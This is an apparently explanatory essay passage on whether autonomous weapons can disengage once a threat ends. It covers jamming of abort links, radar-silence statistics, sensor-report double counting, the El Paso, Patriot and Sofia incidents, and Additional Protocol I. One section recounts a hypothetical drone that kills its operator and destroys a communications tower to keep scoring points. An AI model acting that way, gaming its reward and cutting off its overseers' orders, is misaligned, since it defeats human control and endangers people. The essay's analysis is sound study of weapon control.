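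The claim is more reasonably read as meaning that the operator can send an abort order until it is physically too late. It can't be literally true, because the weapon needs some time to turn away even if the order arrives instantly. Even if the operator can abort until then, that might not help much. An IAI executive told Lappin that the Mini Harpy is meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and that it destroys them within seconds of their appearance. If the whole attack took less than the 15 seconds in the ambulance example, an operator with those delays couldn't respond to anything that changed after the attack began.

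IAI makes a similar promise about a larger weapon, the Harop. According to the company's October 2025 brochure, *HAROP*, the weapon operates under remote human supervision and "may be aborted if required". The brochure also advertises immunity to jamming of GNSS (satellite navigation systems such as GPS) as an answer to communication problems. Resistance to this jamming helps the weapon to know where it is, but it doesn't show that the operator's order will get through.

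In its two statements, IAI doesn't describe how the abort function performs when an enemy jams the operator's link, or give any test results. Armies that buy these weapons have good reason to test this and may have done so, but Bode and Watts found that gaps in public information made it hard to judge how much control operators have. Until there are results from tests under jamming, the safest reading is that an operator can abort while the link works. In Ukraine, links often fail in the last seconds of a dive, when an operator would need a working link to abort "up to the last moment".

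### Is an out-of-date supervisor better than none?

A sceptic might say that an operator with an outdated picture of the situation only appears to be in control. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army's research laboratory, agree with Roff and Moyes that merely pressing a button isn't control. They also worry about people who supervise a machine's output but can't intervene meaningfully.

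Such a supervisor may even do harm. Commanders may approve a riskier attack because they believe somebody can still call it off. The operator may mistake an old picture for a live one and act on it with confidence. People with poor information make deadly mistakes even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Madison and colleagues describe how an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, after communications between units broke down.

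The strength of this argument depends on what the operator can do. If she can steer the drone to a new target, an old picture is dangerous, because the truck she saw at a crossroads ten seconds ago may have driven off and a bus may have taken its place. If she can only stop the attack, her typical mistake will be to spare something she should have hit. That can also get people killed, for instance if the target is a launcher about to fire, but the drone itself won't hit anyone new as long as it has somewhere safe to go.

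An operator with a delayed view can still prevent a mistaken attack when the evidence of the mistake lasts longer than the delay. An image that is ten seconds old will still show a red cross painted on a roof, and the operator needs no image to follow an order to respect a ceasefire. Her veto comes too late when the situation changes suddenly, such as when an ambulance arrives 12 seconds before impact and she needs 15 seconds to stop the attack. Delay is therefore a good reason to restrict her power to choose new targets, and for commanders not to rely on her as a safeguard, but a poor reason to take away her power to stop an attack.

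There is more disagreement about what to do when the link is too poor even for that. Bode and Watts want states to preserve "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, which is impossible while the link is down. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micro-manages it. They would rather have people command autonomous machines as officers command subordinates, by setting a mission's purpose and limits and leaving room for initiative. Their approach can still be used during an outage, but the weapon would then be following instructions that its commander gave before she knew what would change.

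## Why is it hard for a weapon to recognise that a threat has ended?

A commander can order a weapon to break off its attack once the threat is over, but the order is useful only if the weapon's software can detect the change. It can usually detect only indirect signs, such as a vehicle that has stopped moving or a radar that has stopped transmitting. An enemy who still intends to fight often has good reasons to stop moving or transmitting too.

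### Where the target is, what it is and whether it is dangerous

An order to attack can depend on where a target is, what it is, and whether it still threatens anyone. These facts become outdated at different rates.

The location of a moving target goes stale within minutes. Take the tank formation in Just Security's example, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before the brigade launched its drones. If a tank drives at 30 km/h, by the time of the launch it could be anywhere within 10 km of where the aircraft saw it:

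distance = 30 km/h × 1/3 hour = 10 km

area = π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

This is an upper limit, because tanks can't drive through lakes and rarely travel in straight lines. But the area grows with the square of the delay. If the drones needed another 20 minutes to arrive, the report would be 40 minutes old and the search area would be about 1,257 square kilometres, four times as large.

A target's identity usually changes slowly. A tank will still be a tank in 20 minutes, though it may have become a wreck. Other vehicles can switch between military and civilian use more quickly. In a 2019 article for NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, an American pilot who flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo in 1999 recalled seeing Serbian troops take over civilian vehicles and drive them from village to village. NATO's rules prohibited attacks on civilian vehicles. A car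 that soldiers had taken in the morning might carry its owner's family again by the evening, and it would look the same from the air.

A target can stop being a threat in seconds, for instance when a tank crew climbs out with their hands up. A ceasefire can end the threat from every tank in the country at once without changing anything a camera could see. Under status-based targeting, a surrender or a ceasefire could remove the reason to attack the tanks, but a pause in their fire wouldn't.

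New observations update some of the three facts better than others. A drone that reaches the area may find a tank that isn't one of those the operator selected. Suppose the search area also contains two tanks from another unit, which has agreed to surrender. Software that recognises tanks by their shape can't distinguish them from the original formation. Because the original location is out of date, permission to attack particular tanks would in effect become permission to attack any tank in a large area. Just Security suggests that letting the swarm hunt for scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. If the swarm then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack was responsible.

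### How anti-radiation weapons treat silence

A radar might seem like an easier case because it emits signals when it is operating. An anti-radiation weapon uses a receiver to detect these signals and estimate their direction, then steers towards the source without needing a picture of the target.

The crew can defeat this method by switching the radar off. The American HARM missile quickly loses its guidance when a radar goes quiet, even briefly, according to Bolkcom (2001) in *Electronic Warfare Is Dragging*. The missile therefore loses its target once the radar stops guiding missiles at anyone, but this is a poor safeguard because the missile still has to come down somewhere. Engineers saw the loss of guidance as a defect and have spent decades trying to fix it.

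One solution is for the weapon to wait for the radar to come back on. In the early 1980s Northrop began developing Tacit Rainbow, a small jet-powered missile, for the US Air Force. North Vietnamese crews had escaped earlier missiles by switching their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. While its fuel lasted, Tacit Rainbow could patrol until the radar came back on and then attack again. Air Force officials said that in a May 1989 test it homed in on its target even though the radar had shut down once during the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1989). Budget cuts ended the programme in 1991.

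The Harpy also loiters while it searches. Its maker, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous" in *HARPY* (2025), and Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is to launch it. IAI had disputed this in 2015, telling Saxon that a person always took part in acquiring targets and that its current systems had no loitering mode, which is hard to reconcile with its publicity. Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode, so it is mainly evidence of what engineers can build.

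The other solution is to add a second sensor. The AARGM, an upgraded HARM, first follows a radar's signals, then uses its own small radar to find the target in the last part of the flight. *AARGM*, from the US Navy's air systems command (NAVAIR), lists targets that use "shutdown tactics" among the missile's main targets. The Mini Harpy combines a radar-signal receiver with a camera so that it can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets", according to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025). IAI offers the weapon with either an operator in control or full autonomy. The Harop's camera lets an operator attack a radar that has shut down, according to Airforce Technology.

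A second sensor can make an attack more precise and may keep a missile from wandering when the radar's signal disappears. AARGM crews can also mark out zones where the missile should or shouldn't come down. A camera pointed at the antenna or a small radar in the missile's nose can locate and identify a silent radar, but neither can show whether the crew inside the vehicle are hiding or have been ordered to surrender.

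It's also unclear how well the newest of these missiles, the longer-range AARGM-ER, works. It completed only one of its three weapon tests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The office judged the data insufficient for even a preliminary view of the missile's effectiveness. Inadequate test ranges are part of the problem. In *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, from about 2004, Pentagon testers warned that their ranges weren't good enough to evaluate how well the original AARGM distinguished between targets. DOT&E still finds that most ranges can't reproduce the conditions needed to test the newer missile.

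### Why crews go silent

Armed forces want weapons that persist because radar crews often switch off their radars to survive. NATO learned this over Serbia and Kosovo in 1999, as Benjamin Lambeth describes in RAND's *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (2002; SEAD is the suppression of enemy air defences). Serbian crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. NATO fired at least 743 HARM anti-radar missiles during the war, yet in its final week spokesmen could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 missile batteries.

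These tactics made the Serbian missiles less accurate but saved most of the batteries, according to *Dealing With Air Defenses* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews on both sides in Ukraine have since used similar tactics. Russian operators "rapidly learned to turn off their radar" when Ukraine began firing HARMs, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI. Ukrainian crews used "pop-up" tactics that made Russia's anti-radiation missiles less effective, according to JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power.

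A radar often goes quiet because its crew is reacting to the weapon. Justin Bronk of RUSI says Ukraine's HARM anti-radiation missiles now serve mainly to make Russian crews switch off their radars and move, which gives other missiles a short time to get through. A loitering weapon can extend that time, but only if it stays. A rule to disengage as soon as the radar went quiet would defeat the purpose of the mission, because the crew could then switch the radar back on and start shooting.

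Even in a pure case of self-defence, an air-defence battery may still be a threat after its radar stops transmitting. Russian short-range air defences can take target information from radars elsewhere and ambush aircraft that fly over them, according to RUSI. Lambeth cites press reports that the Serbian battery that shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999 wasn't operating in its normal radar-guided mode.

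### How much does silence prove?

Silence can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how often a working radar would normally transmit. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a radar is active, meaning that its crew could still use it, and a 20% chance that it's broken or abandoned and will never transmit again. The weapon then detects nothing for *n* minutes. If an active radar transmits in a share *e* of minutes, and each minute is independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives:

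chance that the radar is active = 0.8 × (1 − *e*)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − *e*)ⁿ + 0.2]

If an active radar transmits in 30% of minutes, it has a 0.7⁵, or roughly 17%, chance of staying silent for five minutes. Multiplying this by the initial 80% gives about 0.13. Set against the 0.20 for a dead radar, that leaves a chance of about 40% that the radar is active. The result is very different if the crew is hiding and transmits in only 2% of minutes:

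| Minutes of silence | Active radars transmit in 30% of minutes | Active radars transmit in 2% of minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% |
| 60 | almost 0% | 54% |

Ten minutes of silence is strong evidence that the radar no longer works if its crew would normally have used it in that time, but it is almost no evidence if the crew would have kept it off to hide. Even after an hour, the Mini Harpy's full endurance according to IAI's 2025 brochure, the radar in the second case is still more likely to be working than not.

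The weapon's software can't observe which kind of crew it faces. Suppose half of the crews with active radars are hiding and the other half aren't. After ten silent minutes, the chance that the radar is active is about 63%. Hiding crews account for nearly all of that 63%, because most of the others would have transmitted by then. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely a radar that is still active belongs to a crew that is good at hiding.

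Programmers could estimate a crew's habits from past behaviour, but habits change quickly during a war. In 1991, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95% by the sixth day of the air campaign, which Lambeth attributes to crews learning that transmitting invited attack. If the whole decline came from crews hiding, a radar that had transmitted in 30% of minutes would then transmit in only 1.5%. A weapon with settings based on the first day would stop searching for radars that were still dangerous, while one with settings based on the sixth day might spend hours searching for a radar whose crew had abandoned it.

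These figures are illustrative, and the assumption that each minute is independent is too simple. A crew may switch on only when an aircraft comes within range, so we learn very little from an hour of silence when no aircraft is there.

A radar transmission is also weak evidence that a threat continues. During a ceasefire, a crew might keep its radar on to watch for violations. An anti-radiation weapon overhead would then have a strong signal and an accurate location, but neither would show that the fighting had stopped. A message from headquarters would provide that information, but it would have to reach the weapon.

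### When weapons share old reports

Weapons that exchange information can, in theory, keep treating a threat as active after it has ended. Suppose the odds that a radar is active start out even, and one drone detects a transmission that raises them to 4 to 1, the 80% used above. It passes this estimate to a second drone, which hasn't detected anything. The second drone sends the estimate back, and the first drone's software counts it as a new sighting, although it is based only on the first drone's own detection.

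If the software counts the one transmission four times, the odds that the radar is active become 256 to 1. Ten minutes of silence from a radar that normally transmits in 30% of minutes should have lowered the estimated chance to 10%, but the group's estimate would still be about 88%.

Engineers call this "rumour propagation" or "data incest", and its mathematics is well established. *State Estimation* (2026) works through a case in which two machines keep passing the same measurement back and forth. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although neither has gained new information.

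There are two main ways to avoid counting the same information twice. One is to record where each piece of information came from. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), this is straightforward if the network branches like a tree or if every machine is connected to every other. A group of drones that keeps losing its links under jamming probably won't stay in either arrangement. The other is to combine reports cautiously, as if they might overlap, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends when it is unclear whether the reports are independent. This works in any network but discards some new information, as *On Generalized Bayesian Data Fusion with Complex Models in Large Scale Networks* (2013) acknowledges. Neither method corrects for a report's age, so the software could count a sighting only once and still give it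 too much weight an hour later.

Less communication is sometimes better. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Talamali and colleagues whose title states that robot swarms "adapt better to changes with constrained communication". A partly broken network might therefore correct some errors faster than a perfect one, but it would be worse at spreading news of a ceasefire.

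All of this work concerns robots and sensors in general. The same danger may exist for weapons, but there appears to be no public record of a group of them relaying an old report to one another as if it were new and attacking a threat that had already ended.

Duplicate reports have misled people too, although in Lambeth's example they made a real threat look smaller rather than larger. When a Serbian missile chased one NATO aircraft, ten other pilots might see it and report an unguided launch that threatened nobody. Only the pilot who had dodged it would report that it was guided. Commanders at first concluded that most of the missiles were unguided. When analysts combined the information and removed the duplicates, they found that perhaps as many as a third had been guided.

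### Four reasons a weapon may fail to disengage

Suppose the drone from the opening example destroys the silent radar an hour after the ceasefire began. Four quite different things could have gone wrong, and the wreckage would look much the same in each case.

The designers may have built the drone to wait out a silence and then attack anyway, as it did. In that case, better sensors wouldn't have helped, because no rule in the software made it stop. Someone would have to add one and accept that some hiding crews would survive as a result.

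The drone may instead have had a suitable rule but failed to detect the change that should have triggered it. Perhaps the crew had walked away under a white flag while the camera was pointing elsewhere, or the software had given too much weight to an old sighting. A better camera might detect the white flag, but it wouldn't detect the ceasefire, which left no trace at the radar site.

The commander may have sent a stop order that never arrived, or that arrived after the abort window had closed. In that case the people did their job and the communication link failed. Blaming the drone's target recognition would be misleading, because it may have worked perfectly.

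Or perhaps nobody gave the order. The commander might not have heard about the ceasefire, or might have assumed the drone had already crashed. An operator might have trusted the software and seen no reason to step in. Or the commander might have known everything and let the attack go ahead, which would be her choice rather than a failure of control.

These causes can combine. A commander who knows that the link is down may not send an order, and designers who expect the link to fail may therefore build a weapon that continues its mission without it. To determine which causes were involved, an investigator would need the weapon's programmed rules, its sensor data, a record of the messages that crossed the link, and an account of what people at the command post knew and when. Armed forces rarely publish any of these.

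## Which weapons are known to have kept attacking after the threat ended?

There is no verified public case of a modern autonomous weapon that kept attacking after an enemy's radar or radio signals had stopped. The nearest documented case, from 1989, didn't involve such signals. An automatic gun on an American ship, USS El Paso, reportedly fired again at a target drone it had already shot down, and its rounds killed an officer on another ship. Two better-known accidents were different kinds of failure: Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and an anti-radiation missile hit a house in Sofia in 1999.

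### The search for an attack on a silent target

A case counts only if the enemy's signals stopped because the threat was over and the weapon attacked anyway. The closest public example is a 1989 test of the Tacit Rainbow missile against a radar that shut down during the flight, but it doesn't count because it was a trial and the missile worked as designed.

Autonomous weapons have existed for a long time, but the sources cited here don't show that any of them attacked an enemy who had stopped fighting. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US Navy began developing a computerised air-defence system for its ships in 1956, and the American military eventually fielded weapons that could carry out every step of an engagement by themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four types that can select and engage targets under defined conditions: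 the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship-defence system, Patriot and loitering munitions like the Harpy. War on the Rocks says something similar about anti-radiation missiles.

Public lists of AI incidents don't help much either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which might have. OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a drone that fired a missile in a Californian test while a human controlled the decision to shoot. The monitor classes the test as a hazard because it harmed nobody, according to an explanation written by an AI system. Because the monitor relies on news stories, it can't include incidents that no journalist has heard about.

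### What happened on USS El Paso?

On October 11, 1989, the American ships El Paso and Iwo Jima were taking part in a gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. El Paso carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft by itself. According to the usual account, the gun hit a target drone, then treated the falling drone as a continuing threat and fired at it again. Rounds hit the bridge of Iwo Jima, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

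Kirtley's death isn't in doubt, but the second engagement is less certain. The Navy said at the time that unidentified objects fired from the Phalanx had struck the two men, which doesn't explain why the gun fired. No official inquiry appears to be public. Some later accounts wrongly date the accident to October 13, a day after newspapers reported it.

The accident is also missing from a long list of naval accidents published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office. This is weak evidence against it, because the Command acknowledges that its data are incomplete. The list also omits a collision a few weeks later that killed the navigator of the destroyer Kinkaid, which the Los Angeles Times' *Collision at Sea Adds to List of Navy's Mishaps* (1989) reported. By then, 102 Navy personnel had died that year in training and routine operations, the highest toll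 of the decade, so one more death in an exercise may not have attracted much attention.

If the usual account is right, the mistake could have come from how Phalanx picks its targets, which is mainly by their movement. An object qualifies if it is approaching the ship, could still manoeuvre to hit it, and is travelling within a set range of speeds. A drone falling near the ship can meet all three conditions. Phalanx is also supposed to confirm its kills, so either it had no suitable rule for a wreck that was still approaching, or it had one and the radar failed to detect that the drone was disabled. Determining which would require the gun's own data from that afternoon.

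It's also debatable whether the threat had ended. In 1983, a Phalanx on another American ship, USS Antrim, destroyed a target drone at close range. The debris bounced off the sea and hit the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. So shooting at a falling drone isn't always a mistake. The more obvious mistake on El Paso was letting the gun fire while Iwo Jima was in the way, and the people who planned and ran the exercise were responsible for preventing that.

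The gun was on El Paso itself, so the crew didn't depend on a radio link to stop it, but they had very little time. Early versions of Phalanx fired up to 3,000 rounds a minute, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. At 50 rounds a second, the gun could have fired up to 100 more rounds if a sailor took two seconds to react.

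The War Zone describes a 1996 accident that is a good reason to be careful about blaming the gun. A Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the area the gun could engage, although people had at first blamed the machine. Two years earlier, a Phalanx on a Taiwanese frigate had shot down a civilian jet on similar target-towing duty and killed all four people aboard, and an investigation again found a series of human errors. Without a published inquiry, we can't rule out human error in the El Paso case either.

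### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at incoming ballistic missiles and aircraft. Fox News reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British one in separate incidents, killing three people. The Boston Globe investigated the case of one of the dead, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

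The best public source is a short summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The full report is classified. According to the summary, Patriot had no air-defence role in the invasion, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. In one shootdown, the system misidentified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and in the other as a ballistic missile.

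Neither aircraft was ever a threat, so the shootdowns aren't examples of a weapon failing to disengage after a threat ended. But the weaknesses that contributed to them could also make a weapon fail to detect that a threat has ended.

The Board found that the radio system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the system. Communication between American air-defence systems was another weakness. The Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and that some batteries had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters. Somebody elsewhere might have known that an aircraft was friendly without being able to tell the crew in time. News of a ceasefire could also fail to reach a crew in time.

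The Board also criticised how crews used the system. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow to approve each shot. But in Iraq, Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

These numbers explain how a seemingly rare error can become a serious one. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But if we count what the Patriots fired at, the summary describes nine missiles and two friendly aircraft:

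share of targets that were friendly = 2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

The share depends on how many real threats there are as well as how often the software makes mistakes. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%. After a ceasefire that everyone respects, no real threats remain, so every shot is a mistake, even if the software is just as accurate as before. Settings that are reasonable during a missile attack can therefore be unreasonable after a ceasefire.

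The Patriot crews were at the controls, so in principle they could have stopped the weapons. The Board's remedy was to give operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. A crew that takes longer to check each target may spare a friendly aircraft, but it may also let a missile through. The Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

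SpaceNews reported that, according to the summary, the Patriots had "too much autonomy". This fairly reflects the Board's criticism of automatic operation, but the Board listed the failed identification system first. It also wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The public evidence best fits the second and fourth causes from the radar example, because the system failed to recognise what it had detected and nobody gave an effective order to stop.

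### The missile that landed in Sofia

On April 28, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a HARM anti-radiation missile hit a house in Gorna Banya, a suburb of the Bulgarian capital, Sofia. Nobody was hurt. Bulgaria wasn't a party to the war, and Sofia is roughly 50 kilometres from the Serbian border. NATO said one of its aircraft had fired the missile in self-defence at a Yugoslav air-defence radar. Several other stray missiles landed in Bulgaria during the campaign.

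A radar shutdown could explain the accident, because HARMs of that period easily lost their guidance. But it isn't clear that the radar had shut down. The missile could also have malfunctioned or followed another signal.

Even if the radar had stopped transmitting, the Sofia incident would be almost the opposite of the case at issue. The missile would have lost its target and kept flying because it had no way to return and nowhere safe to go. Its sensor could do little about that, and a pilot couldn't recall a HARM after launch. None of the four causes fits this well, but the first is closest because the missile had no suitable rule for what to do after losing the signal.

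The missiles known to have reached Bulgaria were a small share of the HARMs that NATO fired in the campaign, and they were the ones most likely to be noticed. A missile that lost its signal and landed in a Serbian field would have looked like other wreckage from the bombing.

| Case | What had ended? | What could the weapon sense? | Was a stop order possible? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
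| USS El Paso, 1989 | Reportedly the drone's flight, though its wreckage may still have been dangerous | The drone's position, speed and direction | Yes, but the crew had seconds at most | No suitable rule, or failure to detect that the drone was finished |
| Patriot, 2003 | Nothing, because the aircraft were friendly | The aircraft's movements, plus an unreliable identification signal | Yes, by the crew at the controls | Wrong classification, and no effective order to stop |
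| Sofia, 1999 | Possibly the radar's transmission | Radar signals | No | No safe rule for a missile that had lost its target |

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that resisted orders not to attack. The simulation never took place. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying enemy air-defence missiles. Its operator sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the orders.

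The story spread around the world within days. On June 2, Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that the story described a "thought experiment". Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The correction didn't reach everyone. Asia Times says the scenario was hypothetical, but captions its picture with the claim that autonomous drones "have shown the capacity to act against the wishes of their human operators". *The Guardian*, a story from the Belarusian television channel СТВ, presents it as a real simulation and adds that nobody was hurt. СТВ was repeating the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which was repeating the British newspaper of the same name as the story. All these accounts trace back to the same talk, though they look like separate reports of one event.

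Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and he has a point. If a designer rewards software only for destroying targets, an order to hold fire prevents a higher score, and software that learns by trial and error may find a way around the order. This would differ from all four causes in the radar example, because the order arrives in time and the weapon acts against it. But the story isn't evidence that this has happened, or of how any weapon in service behaves.

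A Small Wars Journal article on the reported test near Bakhmut argues that disputed or misunderstood claims can influence military doctrine, arms purchases and diplomacy long before anyone has settled the facts. An army that believes, even wrongly, that its enemy has weapons that attack without supervision may decide it needs them too.

### Why are there so few documented cases?

Secrecy is the obvious reason. Even after three allied deaths and a year-long official study, the Pentagon published only a few pages of findings about Patriot. Companies can also be selective about what they disclose. In January 2026, a BAE Systems Bofors drone running software from the Swedish firm Scaleout Systems chose and struck an armoured vehicle at a test range. BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the strike in its own release about the event, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own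 target and struck it*.

A loitering munition also tends to destroy the evidence when it explodes. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike were unusually lucky because, according to Hindustan Times, they recovered an unencrypted computer that they could read. A weapon that has lost its link can't send back a record of what it sensed, so an operator who couldn't stop the attack also can't learn why it happened.

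The El Paso and Patriot cases are relatively well documented partly because the weapons hit people on their own side. The same armed forces had access to the weapon, its crew and the victims, and had a strong interest in preventing another accident. When a weapon hits an enemy, the attacker has the orders and the software settings, while the people at the target know whether the radar crew had given up. In a continuing war, the attacker may also have no reason to investigate, because a destroyed radar looks like a success whether or not its crew had stopped fighting.

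How much, then, should we infer from the lack of a verified case? Suppose there have been *n* real incidents, and each has an independent chance *p* of becoming public with enough evidence to verify it. Then:

chance that no case is public = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, there is a 59% chance that five incidents would all stay hidden, but only a 12% chance that 20 would. The 10% is a guess, and incidents in the same war probably aren't independent, because the same censors may suppress reports of all of them. Still, the lack of public reports is better evidence that such attacks are uncommon than that they have never happened.

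### What a convincing report would contain

The most important evidence would be a reliable timeline. Suppose a ceasefire began at noon, a radar crew switched off at 12:05 on orders from headquarters, and a loitering munition selected the radar at 12:40 and hit it a minute later. An investigator would want to confirm each time from a different source, such as the ceasefire order, recordings from another receiver nearby and the munition's own log. If the munition had begun its final dive at 12:04, before the radar was switched off, the same wreckage would be much weaker evidence that the weapon attacked after the threat ended.

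The report would also have to establish why the radar was silent. An investigator would need the crew's orders or testimony to determine that, and preferably evidence from someone with no reason to lie.

Wreckage and video can't show why the weapon attacked, so the investigator would also need its software version, its settings for that mission and a record of any order to stop. Ideally, a specialist from neither side would examine the original data and publish enough of it for others to check. A summary from either army would be weaker evidence, and a story told at a press event would be weaker still.

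Tests could provide some of this evidence before an accident happens. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, has published questions that testers should ask about weapons whose permission to attack is supposed to shrink when their information gets worse. Does the permission shrink at the point the designers promised? Can intermittent jamming make the weapon switch repeatedly between attacking and holding fire? Can old evidence survive a software update? Can a brief return of good reception restore a permission that the wider evidence no longer supports?

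An armed force could test a real weapon on a range by switching off a radar, giving the weapon's software good evidence that the threat had ended, and recording whether the weapon still tried to attack. Repeating the trial with the communications link cut would show how much the result depended on an operator. Published results wouldn't show how often such attacks happen in war, but they would be far better evidence about the weapon than anything now public about the Harpy or the V2U.

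## Can orders given before launch count as meaningful human control?

The law of war requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same duty applies if the attack seems likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

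The United States and some other military powers haven't joined the treaty, but the ICRC treats the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. The customary rule is slightly softer, because it requires attackers only to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

Under the rule, the commander whose drone is hunting the silent radar may have to call off the attack if a family shelters beside it. She doesn't have to act merely because the radar stops transmitting during a war, since it is still enemy military equipment. The rule doesn't mention ceasefires. Her duty to respect one comes mainly from the ceasefire agreement and her own orders, although a lasting ceasefire could also mean that destroying the radar no longer offers a military advantage.

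Article 41 of the same treaty forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of combat. This covers prisoners, people who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they fight on or try to escape. If the radar's crew come out with their hands up, nobody may attack them, but their radar may still be a lawful target.

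Software would often have difficulty applying this rule. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one raising a rifle to fire could look much the same to a sensor. Even governments disagree about some signals. Belgium and France read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk.

A state acting in self-defence may use only the force that is necessary and proportionate to deal with an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that it had acted against Nicaragua to defend El Salvador. The court added that the American action was unnecessary in any case, because it began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the main rebel offensive. The same limit applies to a commander who may fire only in self-defence.

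### Who has to notice?

The treaty doesn't specify to whom a problem must "become apparent". Article 57 assigns some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it doesn't say who has the duty to cancel one. This rarely matters for a pilot, who can see a bus pull up beside the target and break off, but it matters a great deal for a drone that has lost contact with its operators.

The drone's camera might record the family, but software can't owe a legal duty. The ICRC says people must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. Yet if the duty applies only once the problem becomes apparent to a person, an attacker could escape it by not watching, and armies with worse communication links would have fewer obligations.

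The ICRC avoids this result by asking what the attacker could have done. People who plan, approve or carry out attacks must do everything feasible to get current information before launch and, as far as possible, during the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Attackers can't excuse themselves by saying that their weapon made intervention impossible. If they could have used another weapon that a person could stop, the law may have required them to use it.

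This seems the most sensible reading. It means that human control depends partly on the choice of weapon, as well as on what happens in the last seconds of an attack. But it doesn't always favour the weapon with a communication link. If jamming blocks every link and the only alternative is to shell the whole valley, a drone that nobody can recall may be the more careful choice.

If the commander hears about the ceasefire but can't reach the drone, she still has to do what she can. She could keep sending the order, or ask the officers who negotiated the ceasefire to warn the radar's crew.

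Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. In the ICRC's view, every strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last time a person can assess the attack. A strike after six hours of searching would then be the end of a six-hour attack, and the duty to stop would apply throughout. If the attack began only when the software selected a target, it might last a few seconds, and nobody would be able to intervene.

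### The case for control before launch

Gunners can't recall a shell, but few people conclude that artillery is beyond human control. Pilots can't recall a HARM missile either. If these weapons are acceptable, a lack of contact after launch doesn't by itself mean that a person has lost control.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a similar comparison with archery. An expert archer controls a shot by aiming well, judging the wind and releasing the arrow during a lull. A novice who shoots without thinking about the wind lacks that control, even though both archers lose contact with the arrow once they release it. Devitt writes that for most of history, people have accepted harm from an unforeseeable change during flight as terrible but not immoral, if the person who fired acted competently.

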